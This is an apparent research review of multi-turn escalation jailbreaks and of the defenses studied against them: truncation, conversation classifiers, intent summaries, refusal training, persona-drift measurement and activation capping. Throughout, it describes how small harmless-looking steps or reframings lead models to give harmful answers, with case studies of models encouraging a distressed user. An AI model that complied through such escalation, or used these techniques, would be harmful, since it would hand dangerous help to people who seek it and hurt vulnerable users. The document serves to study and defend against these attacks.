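# What defenses against multi-turn escalation reveal about how escalation works

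## Escalation, the four kinds of defense, and what a defense can prove

Companies train chat models such as Claude and ChatGPT to refuse certain requests, like those for help with a crime. In escalation, a user tries to get around that training by starting with harmless requests and moving step by step towards one that the model would refuse if it came alone. Security researchers usually call this a multi-turn jailbreak. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now refuse direct harmful requests very reliably but fail far more often when an attacker spreads the same request over a conversation.

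Researchers disagree about why multi-turn escalation works. The model may drift out of its assistant persona, the earlier turns may change what the last request seems to be, the model may fail to piece together the user's intent across turns, or the conversation itself may contribute little. Each defense changes something specific, whether the text, the model, or what happens to the reply, so its success or failure is evidence about the cause, though often weaker evidence than it seems.

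### How a chat model answers

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hugging Face's programming guide *Chat templates* explains that chat models work the same way. Software joins the messages into one sequence, with markers that show where each speaker starts and stops. It can then add a marker that opens the assistant's reply, and the model writes what comes next. When the user sends a second message, the software joins the first message, the first reply and the second message into a new sequence, and the model continues that.

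From here on, a *turn* is one user message and the model's reply. The *history* is all the earlier turns the model can read when it writes its next reply.

The model keeps no memory between replies. Claude's API is stateless, so developers send the full conversation history with every request, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. Developers can also write the earlier replies themselves instead of using Claude's. Anthropic offers a trial feature that stores the conversation on its own servers, but this gives the model no extra memory. OpenAI has a similar option and still bills all the earlier text in the conversation as input with each request.

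The model remembers nothing between requests, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a page about its programming tool Claude Code. This is true even with caching, in which a provider saves the processing it has already done on the start of a conversation to avoid repeating it, as providers often do. Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)* says the response is the same with or without the cache.

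However, the text the model reads can differ from the transcript on the user's screen. Some models write out reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI lets developers feed the reasoning from earlier turns back in. Long conversations also go through compaction, which replaces older turns with a shorter item. In the version described in Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, Claude writes a summary. In OpenAI's version, the item is encrypted and people cannot read it. "Text" here therefore means everything the model receives as input for the next reply, including images.

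The model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay fixed during a conversation. If the model behaves differently at the eighth turn than at the first, the difference must come from the text in front of it by then, or from chance, because models pick their words partly at random. The model may well have an internal state such as a changed persona, but it computes that state from the history, so the state can't persist once the words that produced it are removed. If an experimenter pastes in a forged history that matches a real conversation word for word, the model should give the same spread of replies as it would after the real one.

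### What escalation is and why single-message safeguards miss it

*Escalation* is a sequence of turns that moves from harmless requests towards one the model would refuse if asked directly. The *final request* is the last user message in the sequence, whose answer would be harmful. A conversation might open with the history of a dangerous subject, go on to general principles, and end by asking for working instructions. The steps are small, and the early ones are often questions that a student or journalist would ask.

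Safety training on single messages shows the model a harmful request and rewards a refusal, but an escalation seldom contains that pattern. According to Ma, Liu and colleagues, such training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, so the model learns to open with a refusal. After several turns of friendly cooperation, the natural way to open is to comply, and the training then has little effect on the rest of the reply. In one example from *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, a model answered safely when the researchers made a request in a single turn, but produced an unsafe workflow when they split the same intent over four turns.

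*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues for detectors that take in the dialogue history, because a filter that scores one message at a time cannot find a purpose that no single message contains. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) tests for this problem with dialogues built around images. Its escalation cases come in pairs with identical first and second user messages. The third message is harmful in one dialogue and benign in the other, and may be ambiguous without the earlier messages.

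How much a single-message safeguard misses depends on the attack. In *THRD*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran two single-message defenses, PROACT and SAGE, separately on every turn. Both blocked every attempt in an automated single-message attack. Against one automated form of escalation, on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, 63.5% of attempts got through PROACT and 86.2% got through SAGE. Against another form, both let through fewer than 5%, so some escalations leave traces in individual messages. The same team built a defense that tracks risk over the whole conversation, and it first stepped in at turn 1 in only 18% of attacks on Qwen and 29% of attacks on a Llama model. This is weaker evidence that a defense needs the history than the team claims, because a defense that first reacts at turn 2 may be reacting to the second message alone.

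### Four kinds of defense

*Context truncation* removes some or all of the history before the model answers, without changing the model or the final request. Developers already do something similar for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that clears old tool results from a conversation before the prompt reaches Claude. The drawback of truncation is that an honest user who spent ten turns explaining a problem has to explain it again.

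A *whole-conversation classifier* is a separate model that scores the entire dialogue and can block a reply. It can also be a probe, a small program that reads the chat model's internal activity instead of the words. The detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) gives each dialogue a single likelihood of being a jailbreak, and the operator sets a single threshold for action. Reading long dialogues takes computing time, and *Defensive M2S* (2026) tries to reduce that time by training these classifiers on compressed conversations. The classifier affects only whether the reply is delivered, and leaves the chat model, its history and the reply itself unchanged.

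*Intent summarization* means writing down the user's apparent purpose, based on the conversation history, before answering. A prompt can ask the chat model to do this itself. The history and the weights stay the same, but the model's input now includes an explicit statement of purpose just before the reply. In compaction, by contrast, the summary replaces the old turns. That is partly truncation, so an experiment that uses compaction tests the summary and the truncation together.

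*Multi-turn refusal training* trains a model further on dialogues so that it refuses at the end of an escalation. It changes the model's weights without altering the text of the conversation. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model on about 4,000 adversarial conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 that touch on sensitive subjects for harmless reasons. The last group is meant to keep the model from learning to refuse just because a subject is sensitive.

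### How researchers score a defense

The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempted escalations that end in a harmful answer. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, write it in terms of a judge that returns 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other, so that over *n* escalations

attack success rate = (sum of the judge's verdicts) / *n*.

Some papers instead report the *safe rate*, the share of test conversations in which the model's reply is judged safe. If every test conversation is an attack and the judge gives only two verdicts, the two figures add up to 100%.

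An attack success rate has to be reported with the number of tries allowed. Models answer partly at random, so the same escalation can fail once and succeed on the next try. Song and colleagues therefore also count an attack as successful if it works at least once in *N* tries. On Llama 3.1 8B, under one judge, the attacks in their test set succeeded 68% of the time with one try and 94% with ten. A comparison between a conversation and a single message is fair only if both get the same number of tries.

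The judge is nearly always another language model, because people would otherwise have to read thousands of conversations. In *ShallowDefend*, the judge received the full history and a description of the harmful behavior, and returned one of two verdicts. A program that looks for stock refusal phrases will count a safe, helpful redirection as a successful attack, and Ma, Xu and colleagues found that keyword scoring consistently overstated the attack success rate against their defense for this reason. Language-model judges also make errors and disagree with each other on many replies, so a small difference between two defenses under one judge is little evidence that one is better.

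A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so defenses also need to be measured for *over-refusal*, which is refusing harmless requests. The common test for it, XSTest, consists of safe prompts worded like harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. On Llama-3-8B, SAGE cut the success rate of one escalation attack from 86.7% to 17.5%, but the defended model also refused 99.6% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 16% without the defense. *TRACE* does much better on both measures. Miah and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 14.5%, compared with 74.9% for the untrained model, and 93.3% compliance on tests of over-refusal.

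XSTest cannot show whether a defense mishandles a long, harmless conversation, because its harmless prompts are single-turn. The paired dialogues of *MTMCS-Bench* come closer to testing this. A defense that treats the first two turns as suspicious and refuses whatever follows will do well on the harmful dialogue in each pair and fail on the benign one.

### From a working defense to a cause

A defense can test a theory of how escalation works. If the defense removes only the proposed cause and attacks then fail, the theory gains support. If attacks still succeed, the theory loses some support. Medical researchers reason this way when a drug with a known action relieves a disease of unknown origin.

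A defense's success is weak evidence of what causes escalation, because defenses rarely change only one thing and some succeed without acting on any suspected cause. In *THRD*, for example, once the system has refused at any turn, it refuses every later turn, whatever the user writes. In a test on the Llama model, switching this rule off raised the attack success rate from 1.6% to 5.2%, so the rule blocked more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But the rule effectively ends the conversation, without changing the model's persona, its reading of the request or its grasp of the user's purpose. (As Ma, Xu and colleagues point out, the XSTest score doesn't reflect the rule's drawbacks, because the rule applies only after a refusal and the XSTest prompts are single messages.) Classifiers raise the same problem, since a blocked reply shows that the classifier recognized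 the conversation but not why the chat model was willing to answer.

A defense's failure is also ambiguous, because the defense may target the right cause but do too little to correct it. If a model writes a mistaken summary of the user's intent and then gives a harmful answer, that result isn't evidence against the theory that the model fails to piece together intent across turns.

If a defense deletes the whole history, the model receives the final request as a single message. Its input is the same as if no conversation had taken place, so its behavior must be too, whichever account of escalation is true. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested deletion in conversations where users pushed models towards wrong answers to factual questions. Removing the complete history returned behavior to the clean baseline in all 14 combinations of model and question set. The paper presents deletion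 as an upper bound for comparison and does not propose it as a remedy. The result confirms that the effect comes from the text of the conversation, but it doesn't show which property of the text is responsible.

Many final requests refer to earlier turns with words like "that" or "the second one". Without the conversation history, the model can't tell what such a request means, so its harmless reply will count as safe even though it has refused nothing. An experimenter testing whether refusal has come back must therefore rewrite the final request so that it makes sense alone.

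Changing only part of the conversation history can distinguish between the accounts, which deleting all of it cannot do. A developer can write the earlier assistant turns, so one could keep the user's messages and replace the model's replies with neutral ones, or do the reverse. Shnaidman's experiment could not separate the effect of the user's pressure from the effect of the model's earlier answers, because the histories contained both.

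How far a result should move anyone's opinion depends on how differently the accounts predicted it. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

new probability of an account = (old probability × probability of the result under that account) / (the same product, summed over all accounts).

In an invented example with invented numbers, three accounts of the cause of escalation, A, B and C, each start with a probability of 1/3. A first defense works, and it had a 0.9 chance of working under every account. Multiplying 1/3 by 0.9 gives 0.3 for each account, and dividing by the sum, 0.9, returns each to 1/3. The defense may be worth deploying, but its success provides no evidence about which account is right. Deleting the full history is the clearest example of such a defense.

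A second defense also works, but this time the chance of that was 0.8 if A is right, 0.3 if B is right and 0.2 if C is right. The common factor of 1/3 cancels, so dividing each number by their sum, 1.3, gives new probabilities of about 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15. A is now the most likely, but the chance that it is wrong is still more than one in three. If the defense had failed, the relevant numbers would have been 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, and A's probability would have dropped to about 0.12.

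Suppose there is an even chance that the second defense makes the model more reluctant about everything, in which case it stops the attacks whatever their cause. The chance of success under A rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, under B to 0.65 and under C to 0.6. The same success now moves the probabilities of the three accounts only to about 0.42, 0.30 and 0.28. It is much weaker evidence about the cause, even though the attack success rate is the same as before. Over-refusal therefore matters for more than users' convenience. If a defense stops escalations while harmless requests go through as usual, it probably hasn't made the model more reluctant about everything, so its success is stronger evidence about the cause.

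## The view that the model drifts out of its assistant persona

A language model first learns to continue text of every kind, and so learns to imitate very different speakers. A company then trains it to answer as a helpful assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this second stage as drawing out and refining one of the many characters the model can already play. On this view, refusing is something the assistant character does. A con man in a novel wouldn't decline to explain a fraud, so a model continuing the text in his voice won't either.

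*Persona drift* is a shift of the model's behavior or internal state away from its trained assistant character. It can explain escalation only if training ties the model to that character loosely enough for a conversation to pull it away, and if the characters it moves towards refuse less. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives good evidence for the second condition. When prompts assigned three open models a character likely to go along with harmful requests, between 65% and 89% of the replies were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models received the questions without the assigned character.

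A stronger version of the view holds that each compliant reply makes it harder for the model to return to the assistant persona, because the reply becomes part of the history and the model continues in the voice of that history. This would explain why small steps succeed where one large step fails, since each step starts from the drift that earlier steps produced.

Because the model has no memory outside the text, any lasting drift has to work through the conversation history. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, found that the drift may be carried by the numbers a model computes and stores for each token, which it uses when processing later tokens. They started with a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to present itself as conscious. They shifted the stored numbers for the model's own past replies about 15% towards the assistant persona, without changing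 the text. When asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the shift and a "language model" every time with it. On twelve further questions, the shift lowered a judge's score for the conscious persona from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale of 0 to 9.

So a model's current character comes partly from its own earlier replies, at least in this one conversation. The experiment doesn't show that each reply makes the character harder to dislodge, as a ratchet would require. However, Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Ududec and colleagues in which a model that had taken on an "evil" persona during a conversation was difficult to steer back.

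### Measuring the distance from the assistant

Lu and colleagues built a measure of how assistant-like Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B are at a given moment. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for meaningful directions in that space.

They began with 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. For each role, they combined five instructions with 240 questions to get 1,200 replies. A judge model removed the replies in which the model had not taken on the role. The *role vector* is the average activation at a middle layer over the remaining replies.

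The main direction in which the role vectors differ turned out to be nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators and consultants are at one end, ghosts and bards at the other, and the model's ordinary replies lie close to the extreme of the consultants' end. The statistical method that found this direction had no information about which roles resemble an assistant, so the result is some evidence that the distinction matters inside the model. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis directly, as a contrast vector:

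*v* = (average activation of ordinary assistant replies) − (average of the role vectors).

They track a conversation by averaging the activations over each reply and projecting the result onto *v*. This gives one number per turn, which is higher when the reply is closer to the assistant end. They simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing. They drifted away when the user talked through emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI, although no user was attempting a jailbreak. Other models can have a similar effect. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate each other for 20 turns and found that some drew their partners towards their own style, though the study measured style and opinions, not refusal.

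Lu and colleagues tested whether a model far from the assistant end gives more harmful answers. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 first turns, then tried each of 440 harmful questions as the second turn. The projection of the first reply correlated with the share of harmful second replies (*r* between 0.39 and 0.52), so it accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the result depended on the character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon is more harmful.

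The role instruction was still in the model's context when the harmful question arrived. The instruction alone could have made the second reply harmful, and the low projection could have been only a sign that the instruction was there. Testing whether the position on the axis affects the replies requires changing that position.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues did so with *activation capping*, which keeps the projection from falling below a floor while the model writes:

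*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the activation at one layer, *v* is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection and *τ* is the floor. Suppose the floor is 10. If the projection is 12, subtracting the floor gives 2, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. If the projection is 7, subtracting the floor gives −3, so the formula adds 3*v* and raises the projection to 10. Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

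On Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%. The models' scores did not fall on four capability tests, which covered instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor using scores on these same tests, so the figures may slightly overstate how well capping works.

This is better evidence than a correlation because capping directly changes the supposed cause. But the jailbreaks were single prompts that tell the model to be someone else. Capping keeps the model in its assistant persona, so it should block these prompts whichever account of escalation is right, and its success is little evidence for any one of them. The capability tests also contain no harmless requests on sensitive subjects, so they can't show whether capping makes the model more reluctant in general. It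 might, because the axis includes everything that separates ordinary replies from role-played ones, including caution about harm.

The case studies are closer to escalation. In one, a simulated user discusses AI consciousness with Qwen and objects whenever it hedges. The projection falls over the conversation, and when the user later mentions that relatives are worried, Qwen denies that the user is losing touch with reality. In another, Llama gradually begins to claim a special bond with a distressed user and eventually endorses the user's wish to leave the world behind. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen returned to measured answers and Llama recognized the user's distress.

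Both conversations escalate slowly, and capping changed the outcome in both. But the harm comes from the model agreeing with the user and encouraging them. Neither user works step by step towards instructions that the model would refuse if asked directly. No one appears to have published a test of capping on that kind of multi-turn escalation, although it would be the most direct test of the persona view.

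### Does compliance work like a ratchet?

Another case study suggests that the drift can reverse. The user's first message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Qwen's projection moved away from the assistant end, and it supplied unethical information whenever the user asked for it. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and Qwen moved back towards the assistant end with each explanation. When the user next asked for help getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs. It had partly recovered without being reminded of its role, even though its earlier compliant replies were still in the history.

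The larger set of conversations shows the same pattern. Technical questions, requests for edits, well-defined tasks and how-to questions kept the models near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on itself and requests for a particular literary voice moved them away. This is a problem for the persona view because an escalation towards working instructions for something dangerous consists largely of technical and how-to questions, which ought to keep the model near the assistant end. The view fits escalation through fiction or intimacy much better.

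One result from real escalations is more favorable to the persona-drift view. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, ran three automated attack methods on three open models and examined the activations turn by turn. Harmful conversations became easier to distinguish from harmless ones as the conversations went on. The direction that separates them overlapped only weakly with the direction that separates successful attacks from failed ones. If a model were playing a character who doesn't mind causing harm, one would expect its activations to reflect the harm even when it complied. But Husieva and Alvarez did not measure persona or intervene on the activations, and they point out that harmful conversations may become easier to distinguish simply because the later messages of an attack are more explicit.

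A simple model helps to state what a ratchet would look like:

*p*ₜ = *a* · *p*ₜ₋₁ + *g*(*m*ₜ)

The position after turn *t* is *p*ₜ, the latest user message is *m*ₜ, and *g* is the push from that message. The number *a* is the share of the old position that carries over. If *a* is 1, the pushes add up across turns, while if *a* is 0, the position depends only on the latest message. A strict ratchet requires *a* to be close to 1 and pushes back towards the assistant persona to have less effect than pushes away from it.

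Lu and colleagues used 15,000 messages to test how well a numerical summary of the latest user message's meaning predicts the model's position. The message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (measured by R²), but only about 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply. If *a* were 1, the change would equal *g*(*m*ₜ), so the message should predict the change well. If *a* is 0, the message predicts the position well but can predict the change badly, because neighboring messages in a conversation tend to be alike and the changes between them are small. Both results suggest that little of the position carries over from one reply to the next.

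These results don't settle the matter, because the calculation used only the message and didn't compare it with the previous position. A message from an emotional conversation also reveals what the earlier messages were like, so an effect of the history may be attributed to the message. The users also weren't attacking the model, and a ratchet that starts only when the model complies with something harmful wouldn't appear in conversations about code or feelings.

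In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) asked three open models long series of questions from two collections designed to test refusal. The models refused about 90% of the questions that came right after a refusal, and answered 67% to 70% of those that came right after an answer. At those rates, a run of refusals lasts nine or ten questions on average, and a run of answers only about three. Both behaviors seem to persist, but refusal persists more, which is the reverse of what a compliance ratchet predicts. Some of the persistence may come from the order of the questions, because Simhi and colleagues placed similar ones next to each other. A model that refuses one question about weapons would probably refuse a similar one even if it had not seen the first.

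The best evidence for a ratchet comes from Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They had a second copy of each model play a user who pursues the same harmful goal throughout. The share of safe replies was 85% to 100% at the first reply, 38% to 61% at the sixth and 15% to 44% at the fifty-first. These figures count replies at each point, not conversations without a failure, so the larger number of tries can't explain the fall. Meanwhile, a safety classifier rated a growing share of the user's messages as safe. If the latest message alone determined the model's behavior, the replies should have become safer too.

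A user can still request the same harm in a mild message that only tells the model to continue. Salmani and Lewis also say that their design cannot separate the effects of length, repetition and the model's own earlier replies. Their results are compatible with those of Simhi and colleagues, whose user asked a new question each time, if compliance is tied more to a particular goal than to the model's general character. A model that has begun to help with a task would then keep helping with it, but might refuse a different one.

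### Drift in long programming sessions

The largest study of persona drift, *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), used 57 real sessions in which people worked with AI agents, mostly on software, and did not involve attacks. The researchers copied the history at various points and asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language was. A judge scored the answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner. They measured drift as the difference between this score and the score after meaningless filler of the same length.

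When given the history of one long session, 17 of 23 models from ten organizations drifted by at least 0.3 points, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B hardly drifted. The session was one of Claude's, so most of the models were continuing replies that another model had written. In a later extension over several sessions, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly drifted.

The drift appeared early, at the first step of the session for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by the twenty-fifth for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across the 57 sessions, it was slightly smaller late in a session than early on. Histories with their parts shuffled, or taken from an unrelated session, shifted the answers about as much as the real ones. The drift seems to depend on the kind of text in front of the model rather than how the conversation got there, so a turn-by-turn ratchet would explain little of it.

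Compaction did not reliably reset the drift. Over 169 compactions, the average change was −0.03 points (95% confidence interval −0.074 to +0.019), while the average drift in this part of the study was only 0.165 points. The interval rules out a full reset, but not a partial one that removes up to nearly half of the drift. If the model's earlier replies kept the drifted persona in place, one would expect replacing them with a summary to help more.

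A short *anchor* exchange worked much better, raising the average score from 1.54 to 2.91. It reminds the model that it is an AI with no aesthetic preferences and no opinions about its relationship with the user, then demonstrates a terse answer to a programming request. Ding and colleagues also tried placebo exchanges with the same structure about unit conversions, headings and numbered lists, which raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16. Exchanges that never mention the assistant's character therefore produced between a quarter and a half of the improvement.

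The rest is also hard to attribute to a restored persona. The test questions are about preferences, and the anchor includes a statement that the model has none, so a model that just follows the latest instruction would score well. On tasks that require an exact output format, the models succeeded 82.1% of the time with no added exchange, 90.2% with the anchor and 89.4% with a placebo. Ding and colleagues also pushed Qwen's activations back along the Assistant Axis. This restored the projection but not the manner of speech, and the score even fell by 0.24 points. However, they pushed at only one layer, and Lu and colleagues had needed several for capping.

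The study is good evidence against steady accumulation of this kind of drift but weak evidence about refusal, because these results concern how a model talks. A model that names Python as its favorite language may still refuse a harmful request as firmly as before, and the models continued to answer questions about their identity as usual. The size of the drift also depends on the judge, shrinking from 0.165 points to 0.037 when averaged over five judge models.

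Prompts can also reduce drift from a character that a user has assigned. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four models play students with ADHD over 1,200 conversations. Repeating the whole description of the student reduced drift by 35% to 38%, and a brief reminder to stay in character reduced it by 22% to 27%. An instruction that named the behavior that had slipped reduced it by 87%. None of the prompts removed the drift, and in Shnaidman's experiments with wrong answers, much of the effect of earlier pressure remained after a verbal reset. If the same pattern holds for refusal, telling a model exactly what to decline will work better than reminding it that it is an assistant. We would learn little about persona from that result, because a direct instruction can change behavior whatever character the model is playing.

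### What the view predicts for the four defenses

Deleting the whole conversation history restores the original behavior under every account, so only partial truncation can help tell the accounts apart. If the model's own replies keep it in the new persona, replacing them with neutral ones should bring back most refusals, even with all the user's messages left in place. Under the ratchet version, refusals should also return gradually as the experimenter replaces more of the compliant replies. If the latest message largely sets the model's position, as the regression by Lu and colleagues suggests, trimming the history should barely change the projection.

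If this view is right, a classifier that reads the whole conversation should recognize escalations that the chat model goes along with, because the classifier takes no part in the dialogue and isn't drawn out of a persona. Other accounts also allow for that result, so a probe that measures the model's position on the Assistant Axis would be a sharper test. The projection onto the axis should fall before the harmful reply appears, and it should fall further in attacks that succeed than in attacks that fail. If it stays near the assistant end throughout successful escalations, persona drift can't explain why they work.

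If the model drifts out of its assistant persona, the content of an intent summary should do little to restore refusal, because a model in another character could describe the user's purpose correctly and still help. But writing a summary is the kind of well-defined task that keeps a model near its assistant persona, so it might pull the model back whatever the summary contains. If so, asking the model to summarize an unrelated text of the same length should restore refusal about as well as asking it to summarize the user's intent. An experimenter could run this control the way Ding and colleagues ran their placebos.

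If this view is right, multi-turn refusal training should work by tying the model more firmly to the assistant persona, so that the projection stays high to the end of an escalation. A riskier prediction is that escalation should also become less successful after training on dialogues in which the model keeps its character through role-play and emotional pressure, with no harmful requests or refusals. If only dialogues that end in a refusal have this effect, the training is probably teaching the model when to refuse rather than strengthening its assistant persona.

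## The view that earlier turns change what the final request seems to be

Persona drift doesn't easily explain escalations made up of technical and how-to questions. Another view is that the model stays in character and still refuses whatever it recognizes as harmful, but mistakes the final request for a harmless one. *Task framing* is what the model takes the current request to be, given the earlier turns. After several turns about a historical event, a request for technical detail looks like another question about history. If the earlier turns were about a story or a draft, the same request looks like the next scene or another round of edits.

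Gaps in safety training could make models easy to mislead in this way. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) examines cases where a user supplies harmful text and asks for a harmless task, such as translating it. A manual review of 500 samples from hh-rlhf, a large public dataset for safety training, found nothing resembling a translation task. If companies' private data have the same gap, models may learn to judge the task more than the text. An escalation that ends by asking the model to revise its own earlier draft would exploit this tendency.

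### Persona, framing and intent

Suppose a school runs a tutoring chatbot that may explain things and correct drafts but must not write students' essays. A student asks what caused the French Revolution, then asks for an outline, then for a sample sentence on each point. Finally, the student asks the chatbot to join the sentences and smooth the transitions, and it does, which gives the student a finished essay.

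If the cause is persona drift, the chatbot has stopped acting as a tutor and behaves like an obliging classmate. If the cause is framing, it is still acting as a tutor but misreads the task, taking the last message for a request to correct a draft, which is allowed. If it has lost track of the student's intent, it is still acting as a tutor but hasn't worked out from the four messages that the student wants a finished essay to hand in.

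Small changes to the ending would tell these apart:

- The student asks outright for an essay on another subject. A chatbot that has drifted writes it, but otherwise the chatbot refuses.
- The student mentions that the result is for handing in. A chatbot that had only missed the intent now refuses. One that thinks it is correcting a draft carries on, because students normally hand in corrected drafts.
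- The school adds a note that the reply would be a complete essay and that the student has written none of it. This corrects the framing, so a chatbot that was only mistaken about the task refuses.

Real failures can be mixed, since a misleading task also helps to hide the user's intent.

### The same answer after more and more history

The best-known evidence for the framing view comes from a paper by Microsoft researchers, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich et al., 2025). It studied Crescendo, a form of escalation that builds on the model's own replies, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of that model hardened with circuit breakers. Circuit breakers are further training that disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text.

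Neither model fulfilled the harmful requests when asked directly. Automated escalations towards ten harmful goals succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original model and 54.2% against the hardened one. In earlier tests by the developers of circuit breakers, single-message attacks on the hardened model succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. The automated judge's ratings of success didn't always match the researchers' own, so the researchers carried out five escalations by hand and studied those in depth.

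They then trained a probe to distinguish harmful from harmless text using the model's activations. The training data was 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless exchanges, each with one request and one reply. They recorded the activations at one layer for every token of each reply and labeled them harmful or harmless according to which set the reply came from. The probe correctly classified 99.7% of held-out tokens for the original model and 99.9% for the hardened one.

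Next, they fed the harmful final answer from each escalation back to the model after different amounts of history. The words of the answer stayed the same, so any change in its activations had to come from the text before it. For each answer they calculated

harmful share(*k*) = (tokens of the final answer that the probe labels harmful) / (all tokens of the final answer),

where *k* is the number of turns the model reads, counting back from the end. With *k* = 1, it reads only the final request and the answer. With *k* = 2, it also reads the turn before, and so on up to the whole conversation.

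In both models, the harmful share tended to fall as *k* rose, usually dropping sharply from one turn to two. The exception was a conversation about firearms, which may have been unlike the harmful examples in the training data. With the whole conversation included, the answers looked more like the harmless collection than the harmful one.

The direction of this change helps compare the accounts. The framing view predicts that extra turns will make a harmful answer look more innocent. Those turns also contain more evidence of what the user is after. If the model merely failed to add up that evidence, extra turns might make no difference, but they shouldn't make the answer look more innocent.

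The sharp drop at two turns suggests that the framing doesn't need a long build-up. The turn just before the final request already places the subject in a harmless setting, so it could supply most of the framing by itself. The earlier turns may still be necessary to get the model to that point.

*TAF-MED* (2026) found a similar jump in behavior among newer models, using medical conversations in which users say they intend to treat themselves. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. Among conversations that began with a safe reply, the share that later turned unsafe ranged from 24.4% for Grok 4.3 to 96.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The users state their intent, so a failure to infer it can't explain the rise. However, the second message differs from the first, so some of the rise may come from the new request rather than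 the earlier turns.

### Three changes to the conversation

Bullwinkel and colleagues also altered the conversations in three ways, again keeping the words of the final answer fixed.

They put the whole history, including the model's replies, into a single user message with the final request. The harmful share hardly changed. When the model answered this message itself, it generally still gave the harmful answer, although it refused in the firearms case. The text was the same, but nothing marked any of it as the model's own. This is a problem for any persona account in which the model keeps complying because it sees that it has complied before. The result is compatible with the framing view, because a transcript can make a request look like part of a legitimate task no matter who wrote the transcript.

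They also masked the model's earlier replies so that the final answer could not draw on them, but left the user's messages visible. The harmful share rose in some conversations and barely moved in others. The model's replies therefore seem to contribute to the harmless setting in some escalations, while the user's messages are enough in others. This is a smaller role for the replies than the persona view would lead one to expect. But the experiment measured activations on an existing answer, so it doesn't show whether the model would have refused.

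Finally, they replaced the conversation with a plain statement of the harmful goal, which consistently raised the harmful share. The model's activations for the same answer depend on what the answer seems to be replying to, as expected under the framing view. But the replacement also makes the text much shorter and adds openly harmful words, so the framing may not explain all of the difference.

### Does the probe detect harm?

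The study covers five conversations, one form of escalation, and two versions of a small model from 2024. More seriously, the probe may be detecting something other than harmfulness, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. It learned to separate two collections of text, and could have used any other difference between them to do so. Its accuracy may also be overstated, because the researchers split the data at random by token, so tokens from the same reply could end up in both the training set and the test set.

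The probe's training data also contained no long histories. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which covers detecting misuse of Google's models, reports that existing kinds of probe perform poorly when inputs become much longer. The harmful share may therefore have fallen partly because the text grew. The single-message experiment shows that the markers between turns weren't the reason, but it doesn't rule out length, because the message was as long as the conversation. A better control would put an unrelated, harmless conversation of the same length before the plain harmful request. If the harmful share fell just as far, length would explain the result.

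A probe's reading can reverse during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in the activations of Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers, false answers scored as true, and a similar direction for ethical answers also reversed. They then fitted a new factuality direction that did not reverse under this prompt, but it still reversed in conversations where the model claimed to be conscious or to have spiritual powers. Readings reversed for questions on the subject of the conversation but stayed roughly the same for basic science questions.

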